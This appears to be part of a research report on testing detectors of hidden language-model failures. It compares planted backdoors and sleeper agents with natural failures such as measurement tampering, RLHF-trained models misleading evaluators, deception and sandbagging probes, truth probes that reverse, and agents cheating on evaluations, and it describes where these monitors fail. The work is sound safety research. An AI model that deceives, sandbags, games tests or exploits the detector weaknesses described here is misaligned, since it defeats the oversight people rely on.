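A model with a planted failure has still been trained to misbehave on a cue, however carefully the tester plants it. A tester can avoid this by training a model to predict measurements that someone can fake, by using an ordinary model that already produces the same output in two different ways, or by collecting cases in which a reading of a normally trained model turned out to be false. Each option is less artificial than the one before it, but also makes it harder to say which inputs are failures.

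### Simulated measurement tampering

The predictor in the vault example has no backdoor. It predicts a picture of a diamond after someone tampers with the camera because the camera will show one and training rewards accuracy. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets built around this idea. Each input describes a situation and comes with several yes-or-no measurements of an outcome. A model learns to predict the measurements, but only the tester knows whether the outcome really occurred.

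An input whose measurements are all positive is a "real positive" if the outcome occurred and a "fake positive" if it didn't. Fake positives are concept-mapping failures for anyone who takes good predicted measurements to mean a good outcome. The AUROC here compares real positives with fake ones.

The four datasets are:

- **Diamond in a vault.** Short Python programs let a "protector" and a "robber" change a list that starts with a diamond in it. The program then prints the greatest shine in the list, the greatest hardness and a description of the contents. The robber might take the diamond after the protector has added an equally hard rock and rewritten the functions that report the other two measurements.
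- **Generated stories.** GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI system that has to make a certain profit by a deadline. In some, the system plans to fool the auditor instead. GPT-4 also judged what the auditor would find and whether the money would really be there.
- **Text properties.** The input is a text and a list of conditional editing instructions. The outcome is whether the last instruction's condition holds, and the measurements are features that this instruction would add. Other instructions can add similar features.
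- **Function correctness.** The measurements are test results, and the outcome is whether a function is correct. A function that should add two numbers but doubles the first one passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4.

Roger and colleagues built the trusted programs in the diamonds dataset from 29 simple action templates that never fake a measurement. The untrusted programs also used 76 harder templates. The training data contained 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 10% were fake positives, 40% were real positives and 15% had measurements that disagreed. Real and fake positives in the test both come from the untrusted set, so a detector can't do well just by flagging unfamiliar programs.

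### Methods and scores

One of the methods looks for evidence of tampering by training a probe to distinguish trusted examples from untrusted ones whose measurements disagree. If the vault's description mentions a diamond but nothing in the vault is hard enough to be one, someone has probably tampered with the description but not with the hardness measurement. The probe is meant to also recognise tampering that falsified every measurement.

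Another method, dirtiness probing, trains a probe to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted positives. In the diamond data, 8,000 of the 10,000 untrusted positives are real. Most of the untrusted examples the probe learns from are therefore ones it should not flag, and it works only if the fake positives look even less like the trusted set than the real ones do.

On the diamonds, with a 350-million-parameter model, the first probe had an AUROC of 0.93 and the second 0.91. A more complex method, exclusion fine-tuning, scored 0.89. It trains the model further on the individual measurements of every input, but leaves out the untrusted positives when training it to predict whether all the measurements are positive. The omission was meant to break the link between tampering and the overall prediction. But a simpler version that ignored the untrusted positives altogether scored 0.90, so the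 method's success doesn't support the theory behind it.

Results were worse on the other datasets. The evidence-of-tampering probe did best on the stories but remained far from perfect. Some probes fitted only to trusted stories scored well below 0.5, so they tended to rank fake positives as more genuine than real ones. On function correctness, no method beat the simplest baselines. The model there was also poor at predicting individual test results, with an AUROC of 0.77 compared with 0.97 for the diamond measurements. It may not have represented whether a function was correct, which would have left little for a detector to find.

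Changing the stories had a large effect on the probes' performance. In an easier version, honest plans seldom sounded like tampering and no outsiders interfered with the audit. Both probes solved this version completely, as far as the researchers could measure. In the main version, the AI system sometimes makes real money by hacking or forgery, so a detector has to do more than recognise shady behaviour. A third version stated whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering. The evidence-of-tampering probe failed on this version, apparently because it learned to detect whether the auditor would find evidence, and the auditor finds none when tampering succeeds.

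Roger and colleagues removed one hard kind of input from the diamond test, programs in which the diamond was safe but at least one measurement would have been positive without it. They reasoned that a detector could flag such programs and still be useful for discouraging tampering. But if the goal is to tell whether the diamond is there, flagging them is a false alarm. A tester interested in concept-mapping failures should put these programs back and report the AUROC against them separately.

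### How natural is simulated tampering?

Nobody trained these models to respond to a special cue, and the fake positives arise from many different combinations of actions. But people or GPT-4 wrote the tampering into the inputs, and the models only read about it. Roger and colleagues didn't train a model to tamper or to evade the detectors. This matters especially for the evidence-of-tampering probe, which learns from failed tampering attempts. A system under pressure to avoid inconsistent measurements would leave few of these, so Roger and colleagues suggest that people could create examples of partial tampering instead.

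The templates may also have left patterns in the data. When the researchers replaced Python's keywords and symbols with arbitrary letters, the model predicted the measurements almost as well, and the detection scores were similar. This suggests that the model relied mostly on regularities in the data rather than on knowledge of Python. However, the methods had not simply memorised the templates, since they worked about equally well on programs with action templates they had never seen.

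Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) later used the benchmark in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* to study a more general problem, in which a shortcut matches the intended concept on every labelled example, as measurements match outcomes in the trusted set. The labels can't show which of the two a model should learn, so their method learns several concepts that fit the training data but disagree on some new inputs. Jenner and colleagues want more tampering tasks that are as hard as function correctness but with strong reasons to think they are solvable. That would make a low score easier to interpret.

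Simulated worlds can also provide reliable labels. In his 2022 essay for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano suggested a model that predicts the readings of two sensors in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules. In training, the second sensor fires exactly 200 steps after the first only when a single moving pattern, called a glider, has passed both. In the test, two separate gliders sometimes hit the sensors with the same timing. The simulator records which happened, so the tester can label the inputs without interpreting the model. Christiano expected such toy problems to be relatively easy, because nothing about them should favor the misleading rule over the correct one.

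### Natural mechanism distinctions

Christiano proposed collecting cases in which an ordinary model produces the same behaviour by two mechanisms. For example, a language model may write that one event happened at 12:03 and another at 12:04 because it represents them as a minute apart, or because it represents the second as scheduled for almost exactly 24 hours after the first. A detector fitted to cases of the first mechanism would have to flag cases of the second.

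In 2024, Jenner and colleagues listed a benchmark without planted cues as a possible project, and nobody seems to have published one since. *cupbearer*, a Python library for mechanistic anomaly detection, could support one because it has a standard interface for new tasks, though it came with only a few. Evaluations of recent detectors still rely mainly on planted failures, and backdoors are the main test in Keenan and colleagues' 2026 work.

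The closest existing work, *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024), separates wrong answers that occur because a model lacks the correct answer from those that occur even though the model has it. The paper reports that the second kind is common across models and datasets. It also reports that different models make mistakes on different questions, so a tester needs to label the examples again for each model.

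### Turning the lying character into a test

Christiano's example of a character who answers wrongly could become a test with a similar separation. The reading under test is "a wrong answer means that the model doesn't know the right one". It fails when the model knows the answer but writes a character who lies. A tester could proceed as follows:

1. Collect factual questions with short, unambiguous answers. Ask the model each question 20 times in different wordings, outside any story.
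2. Count a question as known if the model answers correctly at least 19 times, and as unknown if it does so at most once. Set the rest aside.
3. Put each question into two versions of a short story that differ only in whether the character answering it is honest or lying.
4. Keep the stories in which the character's answer is wrong, and sort them as in the table below.
5. Fit the detector to some of the stories with unknown questions and honest characters, and test it on the others.

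| | Honest character | Lying character |
|---|---|---|
| Model doesn't know | Reading is true: trusted set and normal test inputs | Reading is true: normal test inputs with the cue |
| Model knows | Reading is false: the rare slips form a separate group of failures | Reading is false: main group of failures |

Open questions are better than yes-or-no ones. A model that doesn't know the answer to a yes-or-no question may still tend to give the same answer each time it is asked, so it would get about half of such questions consistently right by luck.

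The table guards against the problem that the names caused in the first quirky-model tests. If a detector has an AUROC of 0.98 when the normal inputs have honest characters but 0.55 when they have lying ones, it has mostly learned to recognise stories about liars. The slips are useful because they are failures without a liar. Simhi and colleagues' results suggest that many models would produce such slips.

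A model that answers correctly outside the story may fail inside it for reasons other than the lie. The plot, for example, might have interfered. The tester should therefore include a failure in the main group only if changing just the character's honesty changes the answer. If the honest character answers correctly in at least 18 of 20 samples and the liar in at most two, the lie is the best explanation. The tester can also have the narrator state the true answer at the end of the same story. If the narrator gets it right, the knowledge was still available in that context.

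A more direct approach would be to trace the model's computation, for example by replacing activations in one version of the story with those from the other. But if a tester labels inputs by their activations and the detector reads the same activations, the test may partly check a method against itself. Labels based on behaviour avoid this problem.

This test is also biased, because it leaves out every question the model half knows. If these are 400 of 2,000 questions, the detector is never tested on a fifth of the material, probably the hardest fifth. The tester could report results for these questions separately, using the share of correct answers instead of a yes-or-no label.

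### Truth probes that reverse during a conversation

Some natural failures need no story from the tester. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found that a probe for factual answers can come to mean the opposite of what it meant at the start. They fitted it as follows:

1. Collect yes-or-no questions on general facts, with equal numbers of each correct answer.
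2. Give Gemma 3, a 27-billion-parameter model, each question followed by "Yes" and, separately, by "No". Record its activations on the answer.
3. Fit a linear probe that distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones.

The first version of the probe reversed when the user announced that it was "opposite day" and a few opposite answers followed. It may have been tracking the expected answer rather than the correct one, an ambiguity like the one Mallen and colleagues pointed out. The researchers then added opposite-day prompts to the training data to force the probe to track the correct answer in both settings.

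Even this sturdier probe reversed during two longer conversations. In one, the model discussed its own consciousness. In the other, it described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. To measure the effect, the researchers subtracted the probe's score for the incorrect answer from its score for the correct one, then summed the differences over questions. If a correct answer scores 2 and an incorrect one scores −1, the difference is 3. If the conversation changes these scores to −1 and 1, the difference is −2, and the probe now gives the incorrect answer the higher score. In both cases, the total became negative for questions related to the conversation but stayed roughly the same for general facts.

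The model's own answers changed in a similar way. The table shows how many it got right:

| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness conversation | After chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The researchers replayed conversations that other models had produced. They got much the same result when they held a similar conversation about consciousness with Gemma itself. The effect was somewhat weaker in a 12-billion-parameter version and mostly absent in a 4-billion-parameter one. A tester who used only small models to save money might therefore miss this failure.

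These results could be turned into a test of failure detectors, although Lampinen and colleagues didn't run one. The failures would be chakra questions asked after the chakra conversation, on which the probe favours the wrong answer. General questions after the same conversation and chakra questions without any conversation would be good controls, since both are normal inputs. A detector that flags long or strange conversations would fail on the first control, and one that flags chakras would fail on the second. The tester should check the probe on each question, because a negative total doesn't mean the probe was wrong on all of them.

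The chakra questions are also better test material than the questions about consciousness. The researchers counted "no" as the correct answer to questions such as whether the model has subjective experiences, but someone who considers that question open would call a "yes" an unsettled case rather than a failure.

Only a few conversations exist so far, and the main ones involve role-play or jailbreaking. Stories that were clearly fictional changed the probe's readings much less. A tester who asks a hundred questions after one conversation learns a lot about that conversation but little about how often probes reverse in ordinary use. Lampinen and colleagues also haven't established what causes the reversal inside the model, so we don't know whether these are new-process or same-process failures.

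### Labelled shortcuts in image classifiers

Natural failures are easier to label in image classifiers. In an example from Reese and colleagues, a model learns a shortcut that associates cows with grass. Each test photograph needs a label for the animal and one for the background. The failures are photographs of other animals on grass that the model classifies as cows. The normal inputs are photographs of cows that it classifies correctly, including some on beaches or roads so that a detector can't score well by flagging unusual backgrounds.

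People can see both the animal and the background, so these labels don't depend on any theory of what the model knows. The tester still has to confirm that the model uses the shortcut, for instance by replacing the grass in a sample of the photographs and checking whether the answer changes. Some of the errors may have another cause, such as the animal looking like a cow.

As with the CoinRun agent, the model may process a horse on grass much as it processes a cow on grass. If so, the photographs would usefully supplement backdoors, which seem to represent only new-process failures. However, the tester can label only shortcuts that someone has thought of. Daniels and colleagues note that research on shortcuts has often relied on labelled examples that break the correlation, such as cows without grass. If every cow in the available data stands on grass, nobody may realise that grass is a second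 feature to label.

### Labels about the world and labels about the model

Some concepts can be checked without looking at the model, such as whether a diamond is in a vault or whether a function is correct. Others concern the model itself, such as whether it knows an answer or intends to deceive someone. Labels for these are much less certain because they depend on an explanation of the model's behaviour.

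The knowledge test in the story example assumes that a model that knows something outside the story also knows it inside. Smith and colleagues describe a case where a similar assumption seems to fail. They told Google's Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very hard to make Gemini give up this identity. They think the prompt may have changed what the model believed, in which case calling itself Qwen wasn't a lie. By contrast, with prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, telling Gemini to stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself correctly.

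The reversed truth probes raise the same question. Lampinen and colleagues favour role-play as the explanation, partly because the probe's readings switched back and forth when the model played both sides of an argument about its consciousness. A tester can label the failures without knowing whether this explanation is right if the probe is supposed to show that an answer is true, but not if it is supposed to show that the model believes the answer. The first kind of reading is therefore safer to test where possible.

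Behaviour that looks like deception can have another cause. Smith and colleagues examined a test that gives a model a hazardous multiple-choice question, a statement that a correct answer would help the user build a weapon, and an instruction to reply with only a letter. Gemma 3 often gave the wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan, which a model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to do. Smith and colleagues suspect that the wrong answers came from a tendency to refuse combined with the instruction to choose a letter. Other models may behave differently, so labels from this test may not carry over between models.

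A model's written reasoning can sometimes show that the model is being deceptive, for example if it includes a plan to mislead someone. But a tester who relies on this alone will label every case of unstated deception as honest. The test can't distinguish a detector of deception from a detector of openly stated plans to deceive. Smith and colleagues see more promise in agents that take actions, because an action can contradict what the agent says, although such behaviour can also have several explanations.

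Wrong labels also lower the score of a good detector. Suppose a share $e$ of the supposed failures are really normal, a share $f$ of the supposed normal inputs are really failures, and these mistakes are unrelated to the detector's scores. If the detector's true AUROC is $A$, the measured one is

$$A_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (A - 0.5)(1 - e - f).$$

With $A = 0.95$, $e = 15\%$ and $f = 5\%$, the measured value is 0.86. Even a perfect detector would score only 0.90. A tester can estimate $e$ and $f$ by having experts check a random sample from each group. The formula is only a rough guide because inputs that are hard to label are probably also hard to detect.

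### Failures that nobody noticed

A collection of natural failures contains only those that somebody found, so it may be unrepresentative even if every label is correct. For example, CAISI (2025), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, looks for agents that cheat on evaluations. Such an agent passes without solving the task as intended, so its score is misleading evidence of its ability. Three AI models rate their confidence that each transcript shows cheating from 1 to 10, and CAISI's published results count cases with an average rating of at least 5. This is a practical way to find natural failures, but it misses any cheating that the models don't recognise.

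An invented example shows how large the bias can be. Suppose a model has produced 1,000 failures, of which 200 are conspicuous and 800 are subtle. Reviewers notice 60% of the conspicuous ones but only 5% of the subtle ones:

| Kind of failure | All failures | Noticed failures | Detector's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 200 | 120 | 0.95 |
| Subtle | 800 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Total | 1,000 | 160 | 0.86 on noticed failures, 0.67 on all |

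This is easy-anomaly bias again, although nobody planted anything. The other 840 failures may also end up among the normal inputs. If there are 100,000 normal inputs, the effect on the AUROC is small. But a detector that finds some of the 840 would appear to be raising false alarms, so the tester should investigate the highest-scoring "normal" inputs before counting them as false alarms.

Using a second team of reviewers to estimate the number of missed failures works badly when both teams notice the same kind. The method assumes that if the second team finds half of the first team's failures, it has found about half of all failures. Suppose the second team works independently and has the same detection rates as the first. Each team finds 160 failures, with about 74 in common. The usual calculation gives a total of $160 \times 160 / 74 \approx 346$, far below the true 1,000. Estimating each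 kind separately would help, but the teams would have only about two subtle failures in common, too few for a reliable estimate.

The way researchers find failures can also favour a particular detector. If they look for unusual activations, the collection will suit a Mahalanobis detector and contain few failures like the moved coin in CoinRun. Testers should therefore record how they found each failure and report scores separately for each discovery method.

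A better remedy is to check a random sample of inputs, whether or not they look suspicious. The check must be reliable but may be too slow or expensive for everyday use, such as a large set of hidden tests for every function in the sample. Random samples contain few rare failures, so this is practical only when failures are fairly common. Testers can make them more common by choosing a setting where a reading often fails, such as long role-play conversations, and checking every answer in it. The result applies only to that setting, but it includes failures that nobody would have noticed otherwise.

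## Measuring whether planted results predict natural ones

A tester can run the same detectors on a planted and a natural test set and compare the scores, but hardly anyone has done this. In the most direct comparison so far, a kind of probe that worked almost perfectly on a backdoored model barely beat chance on a model that had learned to mislead people without anyone planting the behaviour. Later work raised doubts about how natural that second model was. Software engineers have spent much longer studying whether planted bugs can stand in for real ones, and their results are also mixed.

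### A probe that failed to carry over

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training models to give answers that people rate highly. They suspected that RLHF makes models better at seeming correct without making them more correct. In a reading task, the model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and people had three minutes to judge the answer. In a programming task, people had ten minutes to judge a program the model had written and could run their own tests on it.

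The training rewarded roughly what a hurried person would approve. In the reading task, the reward came from a second model that imitated human judgements. In the programming task, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest of the benchmark's tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests. The table shows how people's judgements changed:

| Setting | Rise in approval of all outputs | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
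|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any setting. One wrong program passed all four tests that an evaluator wrote for it but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. After the training, anyone who assumed a program was correct because it passed their tests was wrong more often, and nothing in the output indicated the error.

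Wen and colleagues then tried a version of the sleeper-agent probes that kept the training question "Are you a helpful AI?" but replaced the single direction with a small neural network. They tried different layers and training settings and reported the best AUROC. The probe worked well on a sleeper agent, where the original method had scored 0.993, but on their own model it was "not much better than random guessing". Picking the best settings after seeing the scores favours the probe, so poor tuning probably doesn't explain the low score on their model.

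### What else differed

The two models differed in more than whether someone had planted the failure. A sleeper agent's activations must contain some sign of its trigger, but when a 7-billion-parameter model writes a faulty program, its activations may contain no sign of the fault. If so, no probe could have succeeded, and the result is little evidence about whether good probes transfer.

A tester could check this by training a probe directly on labelled programs from the same model, as Trinh and colleagues did with their hand-over rules for CoinRun. A score of 0.85 would mean that the information was in the model and the sleeper-agent probe missed it, while a score of 0.55 would mean that there was little to find. The account of the experiment includes no such probe.

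The model from before RLHF would be another useful control. It also wrote wrong programs, but it had not yet learned to make them convincing. If the probe did just as badly on those programs, that would most likely mean it doesn't detect programming errors. If it did well before RLHF and badly afterwards, the training would have made the errors harder to detect.

The probe's question, "Are you a helpful AI?", may also have suited the sleeper agent better. It is relevant to a model that writes insecure code on cue, but a model that earns its reward by passing two easy tests has no obvious reason to represent itself as unhelpful. The failure to transfer is consistent with the Anthropic researchers' suspicion that planting had made the signal in the sleeper agents unusually large, but doesn't confirm it.

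### Was the natural failure natural?

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, 2026) re-examined the experiment and found that the code for the reading task cut each story to about 480 tokens, although the passages average about 5,000. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the story. The trained model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, but could still learn to be persuasive. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, their models answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

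They then gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer base model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little beyond guessing. Accuracy had fallen as the reward rose in their copy of the original experiment, but it did not fall here. The missing text therefore explains most of the lost accuracy, but the base model or the reasoning also made a difference. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings. They did not repeat the human study, and they do not report repeating the probe test.

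Wen and colleagues replied in a forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argued that popular training software also shortens inputs, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates a person who has no time to check it. They added that "intentionality is a spectrum". A commenter answered that the bugs put the study in the same category as model organisms with unnatural training. I think the case lies somewhere between a planted failure and a natural one. Nobody chose this failure or gave it a cue, but the set-up pushed the model towards it much harder than a careful developer's would.

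This matters less for the probe result than it might seem. The description of the probe test refers to programs, and the code shortened only about 30–35% of the programming problems. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if such issues explained most of the effect in that task. A model can't represent an error that comes from text it never saw, so some of the wrong programs may have been undetectable. But suppose this was true of half of them, and the probe had kept an AUROC of 0.99 on the rest. Its total would have been

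$$0.5 \times 0.50 + 0.5 \times 0.99 = 0.745,$$

which is well above chance. The experiment is still good evidence that a near-perfect score on a sleeper agent doesn't guarantee success on errors that nobody planted. It is weak evidence about why.

### Deception probes on new kinds of deception

Researchers have also tested deception probes on kinds of deception absent from the probes' training data. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained probes on simple examples and tested them on more realistic behaviour by Llama 3.3 70B, including sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on an evaluation) and concealing insider trading. The probes' AUROCs were between 0.96 and 0.999.

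In 2026, an independent researcher got much worse results with five models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. The test used three of the earlier study's datasets, on role-play, insider trading and sandbagging. For each model, the researcher trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on the other two, which gave 30 combinations:

| Test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| New examples from the same dataset | 0.88–0.91, average for each model |
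| Examples from another dataset, all 30 combinations | 0.468 on average |
| Trained on role-play, tested on sandbagging | 0.157–0.273 across the five models |
| The other 25 combinations | about 0.52 on average |

At an AUROC of 0.157, the probe ranked the honest answer as more deceptive in about 84% of pairs. Reversing its scores would raise the AUROC to 0.843, but a defender would need labelled examples of the new kind of deception to know to do this. These reversals are only part of the reason for the low overall average, since the other combinations were close to chance.

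The two sets of results are compatible. The small models only read text that the 70B model had written, so a probe on their activations could at best detect deception by another model. The datasets also differ in form, with free dialogue in the role-play examples and multiple-choice answers in the sandbagging ones. On new examples from the sandbagging dataset, probes scored 0.99–1.00 even with the 1-billion-parameter model, which suggests that a superficial feature separated the two labels in that dataset.

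I would give more weight to the 70B results when judging probes for large models, because that model produced the deception itself. The tests on small models are better evidence for a narrower point, that a probe's high score on new examples from one dataset does little to predict its scores on other datasets. Johnston and colleagues' misconception probe, which averaged only 0.64 on quirky models, also supports this point. But researchers set up the situations in all of these datasets to bring out deception, so the results measure transfer from one stand-in to another. Transfer to natural failures could be better or worse.

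### What software engineers found

Software engineers want to know whether a set of tests would catch the faults in a program, but they don't know what those faults are. So they often create artificial faults, called mutants, by making small changes to the code, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to". The share of mutants that the tests catch is the mutation score. The tests correspond to the detector, and the mutants to planted failures.

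Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, compared about 230,000 mutants with 357 real faults from five Java programs. They used the fact that developers who discover a fault usually write a test that exposes it:

1. Take the developers' tests from before they added the one that exposes the fault.
2. Add that test.
3. Check whether the larger set of tests also catches a mutant that the smaller set missed.

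A real fault is "coupled" to a mutant if a test that exposes the fault also detects the mutant, so writing tests to catch every mutant might have exposed the fault earlier. Of the real faults, 73% were coupled to a mutant. Stronger or new rules for making mutants could cover about another 10%. The researchers found no suitable rule for the remaining 17%, or 63 faults. In 37 of these, the developers had used a wrong or incomplete algorithm, which no small change to a correct program would reproduce.

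Just and colleagues also generated about 35,000 sets of tests automatically. Those with higher mutation scores tended to catch more real faults, and the correlation was usually moderate or strong. This result covers only faults that developers had noticed, because the researchers started with 1,179 code changes that developers had marked as fixes and kept the 357 that they could reproduce and isolate. A collection of natural failures likewise leaves out those that nobody noticed.

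Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, found a more serious problem. Larger test sets catch more mutants and more real faults simply because they contain more tests. The correlations between mutation scores and real fault detection were mostly 0.35–0.75 when test-set size varied, but fell to roughly 0.05–0.20 when the researchers compared only sets of the same size.

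Mutants were still useful for choosing tests. Among test sets of equal size, the 10% with the highest mutation scores were clearly better at catching many of the faults. Where the difference was statistically significant, the average improvement was 11% in the Java programs and 46% in the C programs. A weak correlation over the whole range can therefore hide a useful advantage for the highest-scoring sets. Papadakis and colleagues also found that fewer than 1% of mutants behaved much like the real faults, so most of the mutation score was noise for this purpose.

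*Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) reports fairly encouraging results from industry. It analysed almost 15 million mutants and found that developers who used mutants wrote more and better tests. It also examined serious faults that developers had since fixed, and found that mutants would have pointed to missing tests for them.

Planted bugs of another kind were much worse stand-ins for natural ones. A fuzzer searches for bugs by running software on huge numbers of altered inputs. Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, ran eight fuzzers for more than 80 years of total computing time. The fuzzers found many of the injected bugs but none of the 50 known natural bugs in the same collection of programs.

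Two features made the injected bugs easier to find. They tended to lie close to code that ordinary inputs already reach, and many were triggered by a specific number in the input that also appeared in the program. The fuzzer AFL found 15 of 861 injected bugs without help, but 655 when the researchers gave it a list of the constants in each program. A harder type of bug was triggered only when three input values satisfied an equation. Some fuzzers avoided this difficulty by setting two of the values to 0 or 1, which reduced the problem to finding a single number again.

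Planted faults can also seem harder to detect than real ones, as Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) concluded about faults that people had inserted by hand. They concluded that mutants, by contrast, resembled real faults. Just and colleagues report that a later study of the same program, using a different mutation tool, found only a weak correlation between mutants and real faults. How faults are planted can therefore change both how hard they are to detect and whether planting appears to work, as happened with the quirks in *The Model Organism Lottery*.

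### A procedure for detectors

Nobody seems to have made a similar comparison for a large set of concept-mapping detectors. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) is a precedent from software testing, where researchers examined how well mutants represent real faults when the aim is to compare ways of ordering tests. A tester could adapt the idea as follows:

1. Choose a model with a known natural failure, and plant several types of failure in copies of it. This avoids comparing two unrelated models, as Wen and colleagues had to.
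2. Collect at least a dozen detectors that work in different ways. Give them the same trusted set, the same access to the model and similar computing budgets.
3. Choose each detector's layer and other settings using only the planted failures.
4. Run every detector on the planted and natural sets, then correlate the two rankings.
5. Repeat the tuning with one type of planted failure left out, and test the detectors on that type. Do this for each type in turn.
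6. Compare how much each detector's recall, the share of failures it flags, drops at a fixed false-alarm rate.
7. Train a separate probe on labelled natural failures, leave it out of the ranking, and use it to check whether there was anything to detect.

Equal resources matter for the same reason as equal numbers of tests. If some detectors get 10,000 trusted inputs and others get 50, the first group may do better on both planted and natural failures. The rankings would then agree even if the planted failures provided no evidence about which method is better.

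### How much a rank correlation can show

Suppose eight detectors have these invented ranks, where 1 is best:

| Detector | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank on planted failures | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Rank on natural failures | 3 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Squared difference | 4 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 34. With $n$ detectors and a rank difference of $d_i$ for each, Spearman's rank correlation is

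$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 34}{8 \times 63} \approx 0.6.$$

This looks encouraging, but eight detectors are too few to tell. The usual approximate 95% interval comes from transforming the correlation, adding and subtracting $1.96/\sqrt{n-3}$, and transforming back:

$$\tanh\!\left(\operatorname{artanh}(0.6) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{5}}\right) \approx -0.2 \text{ to } 0.9.$$

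The data are thus compatible with an almost perfect correlation between planted and natural rankings, and with a slightly negative one. An observed correlation of 0.6 would rule out zero only with about a dozen or more detectors. With 30, the interval would be about 0.3 to 0.8.

Even this assumes that the detectors are independent, and several of those tested on quirky models were not. Adding close variants of one detector would increase $n$ without adding much information. Small test sets also make the ranking less reliable, because detectors with nearly equal AUROCs can swap places by chance.

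A rank correlation also doesn't measure how far the scores fall. If every detector scored about 0.95 on planted failures and about 0.60 on natural ones, in the same order, the correlation would be 1. The planted test would pick the right detector but greatly overestimate how well it works on natural failures. In the fuzzing study, none of the eight programs found any natural bugs, so there was no natural ranking to compare with. A natural test set needs some failures that at least one detector can find.

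### Comparing recall

AUROC can make a large practical loss look small. Take the detector from the earlier worked example that scored inputs along the direction $u$ of the planted shift. A threshold of 2.33 gives it a false-alarm rate of 1%. If the shift is $d$, the recall is $\Phi(d - 2.33)$:

| Size of shift | AUROC | Recall at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.998 | 95% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 37% |
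| 1 | 0.76 | 9% |

If natural failures shift the activations half as much as planted ones do, the AUROC falls by only about 0.08, but the detector misses most of the natural failures.

Leaving out one type of planted failure at a time shows whether a detector depends on having seen that type. In this invented example, the tester tunes two detectors on fixed phrases, topics and quirks in different combinations, and each time tests them on the type left out:

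| Test set | Detector A, recall at 1% false alarms | Detector B, recall at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Types used for tuning | 95% | 80% |
| Type left out, average | 60% | 74% |
| Natural failures | 40% | 65% |

Detector A scores higher on the familiar types and lower on everything else. The tester could have suspected this before collecting any natural failures, because A's score had already dropped 35 points on an unfamiliar planted type. A small drop would be less informative, because all the planted failures might share a sharp cue that natural ones lack, and a detector that relies on that cue would do well on every planted type left out.

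A threshold that gives 1% false alarms on the planted set's normal inputs might give 6% on the natural set's, and the extra alarms could make recall look better than it is. The tester should report recall and the false-alarm rate at the original threshold, then report recall again after resetting the threshold to give 1% false alarms on separate normal inputs from the natural setting.

A set of natural failures doesn't have to be huge to reveal a large drop in recall. With 50 natural failures and a recall of 40%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 54%. That is too wide to distinguish detectors whose recalls differ by 10 points, but it is far below a recall of 95%.

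### What a perfect score allows a tester to claim

Suppose a detector catches all 300 planted failures in a test. If its true miss rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no misses would be

$$0.99^{300} \approx 4.9\%.$$

The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, provided that the 300 cases are independent random draws from the population in the claim. That population might be "prompts with this trigger, given to this model", which doesn't include other triggers, other models or natural failures.

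The claim becomes much weaker if the tester wants to say something about new backdoors. Suppose the 300 cases consist of 100 prompts for each of three backdoors, and the detector always catches either all the prompts for a backdoor or none of them. The test then contains three independent results, not 300. With no misses in three, the 95% upper limit on the share of similar backdoors that the detector misses is

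$$1 - 0.05^{1/3} \approx 63\%.$$

By the same calculation, catching 20 out of 20 randomly chosen natural failures would put the natural miss rate below about 14%. This looks weaker than catching 300 out of 300 planted failures, but it applies to the failures people want to detect.

### What happens when failures are rare

The consequences of a drop in recall also depend on how common failures are. Suppose one input in 10,000 is a failure, and the detector raises false alarms on 1% of normal inputs. The table compares a recall of 95%, measured on planted failures, with a natural recall of 40%, for a million inputs:

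| | Recall of 95% | Recall of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Failures caught | 95 | 40 |
| Failures missed | 5 | 60 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 9,999 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.94% | 0.40% |
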